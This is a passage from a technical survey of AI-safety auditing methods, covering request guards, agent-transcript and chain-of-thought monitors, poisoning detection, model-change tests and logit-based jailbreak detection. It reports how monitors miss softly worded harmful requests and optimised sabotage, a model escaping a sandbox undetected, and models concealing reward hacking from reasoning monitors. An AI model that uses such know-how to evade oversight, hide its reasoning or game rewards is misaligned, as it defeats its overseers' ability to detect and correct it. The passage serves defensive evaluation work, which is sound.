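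Combining monitors barely helped either. The best pair, which flagged a request if either monitor flagged it, cut misses from 153 to 108 but raised the false-positive rate to 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. With false positives held to 1%, only one of 21 pairs beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone, by averaging the two monitors' scores.

The monitors fail together because softer wording also registers as less harmful in the model they protect. Karne found that Gemma's internal measure of harmfulness fell as the wording softened, and so did Qwen3Guard's. Karne then computed the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations from indirect to blunt wording, and added it to the guard's activations on indirect requests that Gemma had answered. This raised the share of requests the guard flagged from 26% to 100%, though their text was unchanged. The same shift computed from harmless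 requests raised it to 96%, so the guard was responding largely to bluntness itself.

Retraining worked better. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests, tested it on the other 197, and reset each version's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with a harm word flagged | Recall on 24 other benchmarks |
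|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests as first written, ordinary harmless ones | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless ones | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with harm words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

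Training on harmful requests in three wordings closed the gap, but the guard also began to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings mostly fixed this. The remaining problem is false alarms on questions such as "how do I kill a Python process". The last version halved these, but its false-alarm rate was still 4.8%, compared with 0.4% for the original guard.

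Adding safe prompts that resemble harmful ones is the usual remedy for false alarms, but it could backfire badly. When Karne trained the guard on the harmful requests as first written plus 1,350 of these safe prompts, it caught only 4% of the answered requests. The safe prompts were mostly indirect in style, so the guard learned to discount indirect wording.

Karne's results cover only single English requests, and the text guards checked those requests but not the replies. The graders who found harm in 86% of cases were also reading text, so a guard on the replies might catch many of the requests that got past the request guards. However, it would have only the softened request for context, and a guard that judges replies by their requests would have the same blind spot.

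### Reading an agent's transcript

An AI agent can misbehave without writing anything a guard would flag as harmful. For example, deleting a log file might be routine in one job and a cover-up in another. Operators therefore usually prompt a general language model to review the agent's actions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical.

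A typical monitor prompt describes the agent's task and permissions, specifies the behaviour to look for, and includes the transcript, which contains the commands the agent ran, the results and, where available, its reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as things to detect. The monitor writes an assessment and a suspicion score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the operator blocks the action or brings in a person. The operator can change the policy by editing the prompt, without retraining.

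How well detection from text alone works depends heavily on how well the agent hides. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AISI test in which a monitor built on GPT-5.4 missed at most 0.5% of standard sabotage attempts but 23% of optimised ones.

AISI has also tested monitors that see an agent's actions but not its reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that researchers told models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex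 actions.

### What the chain of thought adds

The same monitor can also read the model's chain of thought. In March 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* described using GPT-4o, with a simple prompt, to detect reward hacking (earning the training reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task) in a more capable model's coding work. The monitor did much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. The model often stated its plan in the reasoning, whereas an edit to a test file can look like a legitimate fix on its own.

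*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls monitoring a model's written reasoning a promising but fragile opportunity, and urges developers to consider how their decisions might damage it. Google later did such damage by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a penalty for shortcuts that Google mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts, or by taking them without mentioning them.

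Google measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Mentions stayed about level in a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Anyone tracking only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

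Avoiding such penalties won't be enough, because models also need written reasoning less than they used to. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

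In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) traced both abilities to ordinary ways of improving models. Better text prediction and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what the chain contains. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies, but expect chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. Developers can also miss the change. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro's unusually strong control over its reasoning went unnoticed at first because the benchmark for it didn't exist when the model came out.

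### What repeated sampling can recover

An estimate made by counting replies gets more precise as the replies add up. If a token has probability p and the observer collects n independent replies, the share of replies with that token has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

In the five-token example, "Sure" has a probability of 0.661. Estimating this probability from 100 replies gives a standard error of 0.047, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.57 and 0.75, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

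The probabilities of rare tokens are much harder to estimate. "Sorry" has a probability of 0.0045, and even with 1,000 replies the standard error is 0.0021, almost half the probability. Reducing the error to a tenth of the probability takes about 22,000 replies.

Seeing the token at least once takes fewer replies. The chance that it appears in n replies is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when n is about 3/p, or about 670 replies for "Sorry". By the same arithmetic, an observer who sees no refusal in 1,000 replies can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 0.3%, but can't tell whether it is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

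At a temperature of 0.5, the observer would need about 76,000 replies instead of 670. Many services also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. If a service kept only the most likely tokens that together account for 99% of the probability, "Sorry" would never appear, no matter how many times the observer asked.

The same formulas apply to whole replies, as long as something can label them. Karne's eight samples per request have at least a 95% chance of catching compliance only if the model complies at least 31% of the time. If it complies 5% of the time, eight samples miss this about two times in three. Gemma therefore probably answers some of Karne's "refused" requests occasionally.

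Counting samples can't show how likely a model is to write a particular long text. If a passage has 50 tokens, each with a probability of one half, the model would write it about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. An observer with access to log-probabilities for supplied text could compute its probability in a single pass. Resampling also reveals little about an agent that takes nearly the same action every time.

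### When text is enough

Text alone is enough when it contains the evidence needed to make the judgment and the reader can assess that evidence. A working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous regardless of what happened inside the model that wrote it, so a guard that can assess the chemistry needs only the text. If the guard relies only on dangerous-sounding words, it will miss a politely worded version.

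Text alone can't answer some questions. The wording of a false statement doesn't show whether the model knew it was false, and ordinary replies can't rule out a hidden behaviour that nobody has triggered.

Some misbehavior leaves evidence in the text that a monitor may fail to recognize. If a model takes a shortcut in a program without mentioning it, the shortcut is still in the code, and a good enough programmer could find it without seeing the model's reasoning. But a monitor would have to understand the code about as well as the model that wrote it, which is difficult for a monitor cheap enough to run on every transcript.

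## Which checks work with the few log-probabilities an API returns?

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position along with the text. Park and colleagues found that this list omits almost every refusal word during a jailbreak attempt, but several other checks work almost as well with the list as with the full distribution. Truncation doesn't weaken a check if the tokens it relies on are among the most likely at the position it reads. An auditor can often arrange this by choosing a suitable question or position.

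### Questions with few possible answers

One way to get the right tokens onto the list is to ask a question that has only two answers. An operator shows a model a problem and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probabilities at the position where the verdict begins. If q(yes) and q(no) are the probabilities of the two words, added up over their various spellings, the score is

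p(YES) = q(yes) / (q(yes) + q(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.90 and "no" 0.06, the score is 0.94, and the remaining 0.04 drops out.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, tested how much truncation degrades this score. Three open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved problems from two mathematics datasets and then judged their own answers. Gulati and Wunder computed p(YES) from the full distribution and again from the 20 likeliest tokens, using a neutral 0.5 when neither word was on the list. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the largest difference in AUROC was 0.000092. In the worst case, neither word was on the list for 7 of 4,883 answers, and in four of the six combinations this never happened.

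The loss is tiny because the prompt makes answers other than "yes" or "no" unlikely. Even when a judge gives "yes" 99.9% of the probability, "no" usually still ranks above unrelated words. A list of 5 could leave out "no", since "Yes", "yes" and "YES" may be separate tokens and take up three of the places. Every answer with "no" missing would then score exactly 1, and the operator could no longer rank those answers.

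Dropping the log-probabilities altogether lowers AUROC far more than truncating them does. When Gulati and Wunder used only the word the judge wrote, AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.29. For Qwen2.5 7B on the easier dataset, it fell from 0.873 to 0.582. The word alone doesn't distinguish a confident "yes" from a hesitant one, as the probability does. These judges were assessing mathematics, but truncation should do as little harm with a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", because its list of likely answers is equally short.

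Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, use a finer scale. Their guard reads a user's request, together with instructions and some graded examples, and is supposed to reply with a number from 0 (harmless) to 100 (malicious). SelfGrader takes the logits of those 101 number tokens at the first output position, ignores the rest of the vocabulary, and applies softmax to the numbers alone. The malice score is the average of the numbers v, weighted by their probabilities:

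s⁺ = Σ v · p(v)

If the guard puts 0.5 on 80, 0.3 on 90 and 0.2 on 20, the malice score is 40 + 27 + 4 = 71. A second prompt asks how benign the request is, which gives a score s⁻ in the same way. The final score averages the two views:

s = ½ s⁺ + ½ (100 − s⁻)

With a benign score of 35, the final score is 68. SelfGrader blocks anything above 50.

Zhang and colleagues tested SelfGrader against six kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which also served as its own guard. SelfGrader let through 2.5% of the attacks, and the share that succeeded fell from 10.0% to 0.1%. It blocked an average of 1.9% of harmless requests over four datasets, but 6.3% in a dataset of harmless requests that look harmful. Without the graded examples, 70% of attacks got past the guard, and without the second prompt, which asks about benignness, the false-positive rate rose to 29%. The method's performance also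 depends on the model. With Vicuna-13B and a scale of 0 to 9, 18.5% of attacks got through.

SelfGrader keeps only the 20 most likely of its 101 numbers. An API that returns the 20 most likely tokens would give the same numbers if the model follows its instructions and puts almost all its probability on numbers. A list of 5 is riskier; Zhang and colleagues warn that keeping too few numbers gives a handful of them too much weight and makes decisions unstable. A scale of 0 to 9 would fit in a list of 20 but would be less accurate.

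These methods use log-probabilities from the judging model, so an operator can still apply them to a closed model that returns only text by using a separate open-weight guard as the judge.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Other checks need log-probabilities from the audited model itself. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for a kind of poisoning in which an attacker adds a few examples to a model's fine-tuning data so that the model inserts the attacker's chosen content whenever it does a particular task. The model might include "Guatemala" in every short poem it writes. The attack uses no secret trigger word, and the auditor knows neither the task nor the content.

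The first stage, Stage A, narrows down the task by comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from:

1. The auditor assembles 4,229 prompts covering 141 candidate tasks.
2. The base model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens, always taking the likeliest token.
3. Both models read the same prompt and continuation, and the auditor records each model's next-token distribution at every position of the continuation.
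4. The auditor measures how far apart the two distributions are, averages the result over positions and prompts, and ranks the tasks.

The measure in step 4 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares a distribution p with another distribution m by summing over tokens:

KL(p ‖ m) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each model's distribution with the average of the two. If p is the fine-tuned model's distribution and b the base model's, then

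JS(p, b) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(b ‖ m), where m = ½ (p + b)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when they have no tokens in common. Suppose the base model gives "river" 0.6 and "forest" 0.4, and the fine-tuned model gives "river" 0.3, "forest" 0.2 and "Guatemala" 0.5. The average distribution gives these three tokens 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The KL divergence from this average is 0.288 for the base model and 0.144 for the fine-tuned model, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is their mean, 0.216.

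An API that returns only the top k tokens doesn't supply the full distributions, so Sun and colleagues tried keeping each model's k most likely tokens and adding one outcome, "everything else", for the remaining probability. A token missing from one model's list counts as zero for that model. They also tried discarding the remainder and rescaling the k probabilities to add up to 1. They tested both methods on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns of the table show the results of the complete audit, including the second stage.

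| What the auditor sees | Poisoned task in top three | Correct task reported | Wrong task reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distributions | 73 | 55 | 1 |
| Top 20 and remainder | 74 | 55 | 1 |
| Top 5 and remainder | 76 | 55 | 1 |
| Top 20, rescaled | 71 | 54 | 0 |
| Top 5, rescaled | 65 | 49 | 4 |

The rise from 73 to 76 is too small to suggest that truncation helps. Five tokens are enough because successful poisoning has to make the attacker's content likely, which puts its tokens on the list. Treating missing tokens as zero can exaggerate the divergence at some positions, but Stage A is only used to rank the tasks.

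The probability left for tokens the API doesn't return is worth keeping because it helps show how certain the model is. If the top five tokens hold 70% of the probability in the base model and 98% in the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning has made the model much more certain. Rescaling both lists to 100% hides this change.

Stage A returns three tasks for every model, including clean ones, because ordinary fine-tuning also shifts the probabilities, so it is not a detector by itself. The second stage, which uses only text, samples up to 90 replies per task from each model and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's replies and in none of the base model's. In the main run, the complete method identified the right task for 45 of the 53 models in which the attack worked at least 60% of the time.

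The shortlist makes the text search much more reliable. When Sun and colleagues skipped Stage A and searched the replies for all 141 tasks, they reported the correct task for 16 of the 108 poisoned models and wrongly flagged 21 of 30 clean ones. With the shortlist, the same run gave 55 correct reports and one false alarm. With so many tasks to search, a harmless habit of the fine-tuned model, such as writing "make sure" in most summaries, is likely to cross the threshold. Searching every task also took about 31 times as much computing time.

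The audit has weaknesses that more log-probabilities would not fix. The auditor must guess a set of tasks that includes the poisoned one. When Sun and colleagues removed that task from the set, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. The method is also less reliable when the legitimate training data covers many of the candidate tasks. In a smaller test with 12 models, increasing the number of legitimate training tasks from 20 to 40 or 100 cut the correct reports from 8 to at most 2. Expanding the shortlist from three tasks to ten brought them back to 8, but required generating more than three times as much text.

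### Scores for text the model didn't write

Stage A also requires the fine-tuned model's probabilities at each position of a continuation that the base model wrote. Many APIs return log-probabilities only alongside the tokens that the model generates, and Sun and colleagues note that some do not score a supplied continuation. An API that offers "top 20 log-probabilities" may therefore not support this audit.

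The auditor can get around this, slowly, if the API lets customers write the beginning of the model's reply. For example, the auditor sends the prompt with the first ten tokens of the continuation and asks for one more token. The API then returns the list Stage A needs for the eleventh position. Covering every position takes up to 64 requests per prompt, or about 270,000 for the whole set. Using fewer prompts would save money. Five per task would take about 45,000 requests, and with that many prompts Stage A still put the poisoned task in the top three for 66 models, though that result used full distributions.

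The workaround gives the most likely tokens at each position, which is all Stage A needs. It gives the score of a particular supplied token only if that token is on the list. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needs the scores of supplied tokens to study whether an AI agent chooses its actions based on information it is allowed to trust. For example, an agent that has to email a contract to Alice might see her address in a trusted directory and a different address in an untrusted note. The email can go to the right person even if the note came close to changing the outcome.

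Liao and colleagues measure this influence by fixing the correct action as a piece of text, such as "recipient = alice@company.com", and calculating how strongly the model supports it under different prompts. The support is the sum of ln q − ln(1 − q) over all the tokens in that text, where q is the probability of a token given the tokens before it. Adding a conflicting statement marked as trusted lowered the support by 2.08 on average. Marking the statement as untrusted roughly halved the drop, to 1.10.

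A short list of log-probabilities would fail in the cases that matter most here. When the model follows the untrusted note, the correct address may no longer be among the likeliest continuations, so the API would not return its score. Liao and colleagues ran their main experiments on open-weight models, where they could score any text. For API models, they also tried a substitute that makes the model choose between options, which separated high from low cases on GPT-4o-mini but not on GPT-4o.

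### Noticing that a model has changed

An audit is of little use to a customer if the provider later changes the model. Chauvin and colleagues found their 37 suspected changes by monitoring endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each request contained only the letter "x" as the prompt and asked for just one token of output with its top log-probabilities.

Comparing two of these lists directly doesn't work, because log-probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has touched the model. A provider processes requests in batches, on different machines, and both affect the rounding of the numbers. Chauvin and colleagues therefore repeat the request several times before and after the suspected change and compare averages. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the earlier and later samples, and n tokens appear in total, the test statistic is

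S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Suppose the averages for three tokens move from −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 to −0.52, −1.20 and −2.45. The absolute differences are 0.11, 0.21 and 0.04, so S, their mean, is 0.12. Tokens near the bottom of the list may be missing from it in some replies. The researchers then use the lowest value on that reply's list, since the true value can't be higher.

A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would produce. The auditor pools the earlier and later samples, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S, repeating this many times. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "earlier" and "later" are arbitrary, so the original S should be similar to the values from the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as the original.

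To measure their test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. They compared the test with two others that use only text.

| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
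| Comparison of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, or the removal of about one weight in a thousand. Comparing replies became reliable only when half the weights had been removed. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains small added matrices. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

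The short list is enough here because most changes to a model affect all its weights, and so shift the scores of both likely and unlikely tokens. The auditor therefore doesn't need to look for a particular word. But the test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or a safe change from a dangerous one, so an alarm is a reason to repeat the audit. It can also miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes replies shorter. A dishonest provider could evade the test by recognizing the letter "x" and sending those requests to the old model.

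### Counting replies when the API returns only text

Some hosts return no log-probabilities. For these, *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) counts replies and compares the counts with probabilities from a trusted copy of the model. Only the trusted copy has to return log-probabilities, and for an open-weight model the auditor could run that copy on their own hardware.

The researchers send the host 12 fixed prompts, 50 times each, and request one token each time. They sort the replies to each prompt into categories and calculate the KL divergence between the observed shares and the trusted probabilities. Random variation makes this divergence positive even when the host runs the unchanged model, so they simulate the average divergence for that case and subtract it. Counting also truncates the distribution, because any reply expected less than once in 50 attempts (a probability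 below 2%) goes into a category called "other".

Wu and colleagues applied this test to seven services hosting a DeepSeek model. The developer's own service scored −0.0007, which is consistent with no difference. The six outside hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and the test rejected all six as faithful copies on these prompts. The test doesn't show why they differ. The cause could be a compressed model, different software or another model.

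The text counts seem to track what log-probabilities would have shown. The correlation between the two was 0.97, but across only three services, too few for statistical significance. Counting also takes more requests. Chauvin and colleagues used 10 requests on each side of a comparison, while the counting test used 600. The two teams tested different changes, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how many requests log-probabilities save.

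An average can miss a host that usually matches the trusted copy but occasionally differs a lot. Wu and colleagues therefore add a check on longer text, in which the host writes 500 tokens and the trusted copy scores each one. At each position, they take the token's surprise, −ln p, and subtract the average surprise expected under the trusted copy's distribution. If the host runs the same model, these differences average out to about zero over a long text. DigitalOcean had one of the lowest scores in the counting test, 0.125, but the largest deviation in any of the long runs. This check needs scores for supplied text, which the researchers got through the slow workaround of sending one request per position. For 20 texts of 500 positions each, that took 10,000 requests per host, all to the trusted copy.

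### Reading the opening of a reply

Jailbreaks are harder to detect from only a few log-probabilities, because the obvious signal is the probability of a refusal the model didn't give, and the API may not return those tokens. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes to detect jailbreaks from the output probabilities of the first few tokens, using one pass through the model and no second model as a judge. The method therefore needs scores only for the start of the model's own reply, not for text supplied by someone else.

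A detector of this kind can work with 5 or 20 scores per position if they include the tokens it uses. A short list gives the probabilities of the model's most likely opening token and its closest alternatives. If jailbroken replies open with "Sure" at a probability of 0.66 and ordinary ones at 0.99, the top token's score is enough to reveal the difference. A detector that compares the scores of compliance words and refusal words would fail with only that score, because the refusal words would be missing.

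An operator can estimate in advance whether a check will work by counting how often the tokens it needs are missing from the API's list in a sample of real traffic. For yes-or-no verdicts, Gulati and Wunder found both words missing in at most 0.14% of cases. In the jailbreak attempts that Park and colleagues studied, nearly all the refusal words were missing, so a detector that needs them would mostly be using values the operator had chosen to fill the gaps.

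## Which checks need the full logits?

Temporal Logit Observability, a check built by Park and colleagues, compares the scores of refusal and compliance words at every step of a reply. When a jailbreak succeeds, refusal words such as "Sorry" get little probability, but their scores can still be informative. If "Sorry" scored almost as high as the chosen word, the model had probably detected something wrong with the request, whereas a very low score means it may have detected nothing. The check needs no training or activations, but it does need scores for about 100 particular tokens at each position, however unlikely those tokens are.

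The check is meant to supplement the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that end in a harmful reply. Two models can have the same success rate even if one starts to refuse before complying and the other never starts to refuse.

### The margin between complying and refusing

Park and colleagues wrote one list of 26 refusal phrases, such as "I can't" and "Sorry", and another of 21 compliance phrases, such as "Sure" and "Step 1". They then broke the phrases into tokens, which for Llama gave 51 refusal tokens and 52 compliance tokens. At each step t, they average the ten highest logits on each list. If Cₜ is the average for compliance and Rₜ the average for refusal, the margin is

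Sₜ = Cₜ − Rₜ

A positive margin means that the compliance words have a higher average logit than the refusal words. In the five-token example, "Sure" and "Here" have logits of 4 and 3, which average 3.5, while "Sorry" and "cannot" have logits of −1 and −2, which average −1.5. The margin is 3.5 − (−1.5) = 5. "The" is on neither list, so its logit isn't used.

Log-probabilities give the same answer, −0.91 − (−5.91) = 5, so the check needs only the log-probabilities of the words on the two lists, not the full logits. The full logits are the easiest way to be sure of getting them.

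Both lists are necessary. The two averages are highly correlated (0.979), mostly for reasons unrelated to safety, and subtracting one from the other removes this shared variation. In a test on 11 combinations of model and attack, the average margin over a reply predicted attack success with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.622 for the refusal average alone and 0.518 for the compliance average alone.

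S₀ is the margin at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and S̄ is the average over the reply. The crossing time is the first step at which refusal words lead:

t_cross = min { t ≥ 1 : Sₜ < 0 }

If the margins over four steps are 5, 2, −1 and 3, the crossing time is 3, the first step with a negative margin, and the average margin is 2.25. A reply whose margin never turns negative is ranked as crossing later than every reply whose margin does.

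S₀ and S₁ should be the same number, because the model picks its first token from the logits at the end of the prompt. Park and colleagues treat S₀ as a separate observation, but the results are consistent with the two being the same. Averaged over four models, S₀ predicts success with an AUROC of 0.698 and S₁ with 0.699.

### What the experiment found

Park and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B against three families of jailbreak: multi-turn context manipulation, GCG and DeepInception. For each of the 12 combinations of model and jailbreak family, they collected replies to 60 harmful requests and to 60 harmless requests in the same format as the attack. Llama Guard 3 labelled 285 of the 720 replies to harmful requests as harmful, an attack success rate of 39.6%.

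Failed attacks tended to cross into refusal early, while successful ones crossed late or never. Crossing time separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.784. The average margin over the first five tokens reached 0.771, so most of the signal is available almost as soon as the reply starts. A classifier trained on 13 features of the margins reached 0.826.

Raw margins aren't comparable between models. Before a harmless request in attack format, for example, Qwen's margin averages about 13 and Mistral's between 3 and 5. Park and colleagues therefore calibrate each measurement M (either S₀ or S̄) against two reference groups:

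RP(M) = (M_success − M_harmful) / (M_benign − M_harmful)

M_success is the average S̄ over successful attacks, M_harmful the average over all harmful requests, and M_benign the average over harmless requests in the attack's format. A calibrated value of 0 means that successful attacks average the same S̄ as harmful requests overall, and a value of 1 means that they average the same as the harmless ones. For Llama under DeepInception, S̄ averages −0.11 on harmful requests and 0.72 on harmless ones. The calibrated value is 0.84, so successful attacks must have averaged about 0.59, close to the average for harmless requests.

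Calibrating both S₀ and S̄ gives each combination of attack and model two coordinates. DeepInception against Llama and GCG against Mistral had similar success rates (55.0% and 56.7%), but their coordinates are (0.35, 0.84) and (0.30, −0.17). The first coordinate, measured before the reply, is similar in both cases. The second, measured during the reply, shows that Llama's successful replies resemble answers to harmless requests, while Mistral's look slightly less harmless than its average reply to a harmful request. This difference doesn't appear in the success rates, though the coordinates alone don't reveal what caused it.

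The calibration works worst where jailbreaks work best. M_harmful includes the successful attacks themselves, so

M_success − M_harmful = (1 − success rate) × (M_success − M_failed)

At a success rate of 80%, the numerator is only a fifth of the gap between success and failure. Park and colleagues accept this because a high success rate is informative by itself. But the coordinates give little help to an auditor who wants to know why a model fails so often. The coordinates also depend on the reference groups. When the researchers used one pair of references per model instead of one per combination, the larger of the two coordinates changed in 5 of the 12 cases.

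### A stopping rule with an odd condition

Park and colleagues' stopping rule uses this early signal to halt any reply whose margin has not turned negative within five tokens. The rule cut the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, but its effect varied greatly by attack.

| Attack | Success rate without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn context manipulation | 17.1% | 17.1% |
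| GCG | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| DeepInception | 57.9% | 3.3% |
| All | 39.6% | 13.1% |

The rule stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks. In each, the margin turned negative within five tokens, but the model still complied, so a negative margin is not the same as a refusal.

The results on harmless questions raise the same doubt. The rule halts any reply unless its margin turns negative early. Helpful answers to harmless questions should favour compliance words, so the rule should halt many of them, yet Park and colleagues report no false alarms on plain harmless questions. If they applied the rule as stated, the margin must have turned negative within five tokens in every one of those answers, and they don't explain why it would.

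The method ignores word order, so a phrase like "I will not" puts each of its pieces on the refusal list separately. Park and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that common word pieces get onto the lists this way. Words like "I" and "will" are common throughout ordinary prose, while "Sure" and "Certainly" become unlikely once a reply is under way, so the margin could fall below zero soon after the opening of almost any answer. The averages fit this explanation, since S̄ was negative for three of the four models even on harmless requests in GCG's format, though the researchers attribute that to the format of the prompt.

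If this is the explanation, crossing time partly measures how quickly a reply gets past its opening, and an attack format that delays this would trigger the rule whatever the request was. Consistent with this, the rule halted 67% of successful attacks but also 46% of replies to harmless requests in the attack formats. It does respond to harm, but much of its response is to the format.

A stricter version halts a reply only if S₀ is also below 6.3. It reduced false alarms to 12.6%, but the success rate fell only to 22.5%. On Mistral it barely helped, reducing false alarms from 45.6% to 44.4%. Mistral's margins before harmless requests average between 3.1 and 5.3, so nearly all probably met the extra condition already. Each model would need its own threshold.

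Against GCG on Qwen, the rule cut the attack success rate from 76.7% to 8.3%, one of the largest drops in the experiment, but crossing time hardly separates successful from failed attacks there (AUROC 0.519). The rule probably halted most of the failed attacks too. If so, it was close to refusing everything in that format, which an operator could do without any logits.

### A keyword search does nearly as well

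Park and colleagues also tried searching the text for refusal keywords, which needs no logits. Over all 720 replies, keyword search had an AUROC of 0.748 and crossing time had 0.784, with overlapping confidence intervals. Keyword search scored higher than crossing time when AUROC was calculated separately for each of the 12 combinations of model and attack and then averaged.

| Signal | AUROC, all replies together | Average of 12 combinations |
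|---|---|---|
| Margin before the reply (S₀) | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Average margin, first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Average margin, whole reply | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| Crossing time | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Refusal keywords in the text | 0.748 | 0.702 |

Pooling the replies inflates the score of a signal that can distinguish between attacks. DeepInception succeeded more than three times as often as the multi-turn attack, so a detector that only told the two formats apart would score above 0.5 on the pooled replies. Comparing replies within one combination removes that advantage and is closer to a monitor's task of separating a successful jailbreak from a failed attempt at the same one.

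The averages in the last column are rough because two of the combinations contain only three successful attacks each. Park and colleagues also seem to have oriented the scores within each combination so that none falls below 0.5, which makes weak signals look better than they would to an auditor who had to choose the direction in advance.

Still, the case for using the logits doesn't depend on crossing time, because the average margin over the whole reply beats the keyword search on both measures. The average over just the first five tokens matches the keyword search, which can't detect a refusal until the model has written it. The main advantage of the logits is therefore an earlier answer, which is useful for cutting a reply off but much less so for an audit of finished text.

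These figures all depend on labels from Llama Guard 3, which often misses harmful replies. Park and colleagues had people label 240 replies, deliberately including many on which automatic judges disagreed. Llama Guard agreed with people on 102 of the 132 replies they found clearly safe or clearly harmful. The AUROC of crossing time changed to 0.734 with labels from HarmBench's classifier and 0.804 with labels from GPT-4o. The signal therefore doesn't depend on one judge's mistakes, but its exact strength is uncertain.

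### What is left in a top-k list

In their simulation of a top-k API, Park and colleagues also recalculated Llama's margin from the listed words that remained visible and compared it with the true margin.

| Attack | k | Refusal tokens still visible | Correlation with the true margin | Steps with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn | 20 | 2.7% | −0.12 | 58% |
| GCG | 20 | 3.2% | −0.01 | 56% |
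| DeepInception | 20 | 2.0% | −0.07 | 52% |
| Multi-turn | 200 | 10.6% | 0.47 | 62% |
| GCG | 200 | 10.9% | 0.04 | 59% |
| DeepInception | 200 | 6.5% | 0.39 | 67% |

With 20 tokens, the recalculated margin has almost no relation to the true one, and its sign is correct only slightly more often than chance. Even with 200 tokens, ten times as many as the least restrictive APIs return, the signal is weak for two attacks and absent for GCG.

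This happens because the top of the list consists of words that fit the next place in the sentence, and few of those are refusal or compliance words. Llama has 51 refusal tokens, so 2–3% of them is one or two at a time. An average meant to cover ten words then covers one or two, and different ones from step to step. The visible words are also unrepresentative. A word has to score highly to make the list, so the visible refusal and compliance words all fall in the same narrow range of high scores, and the difference between the two groups is mostly noise.

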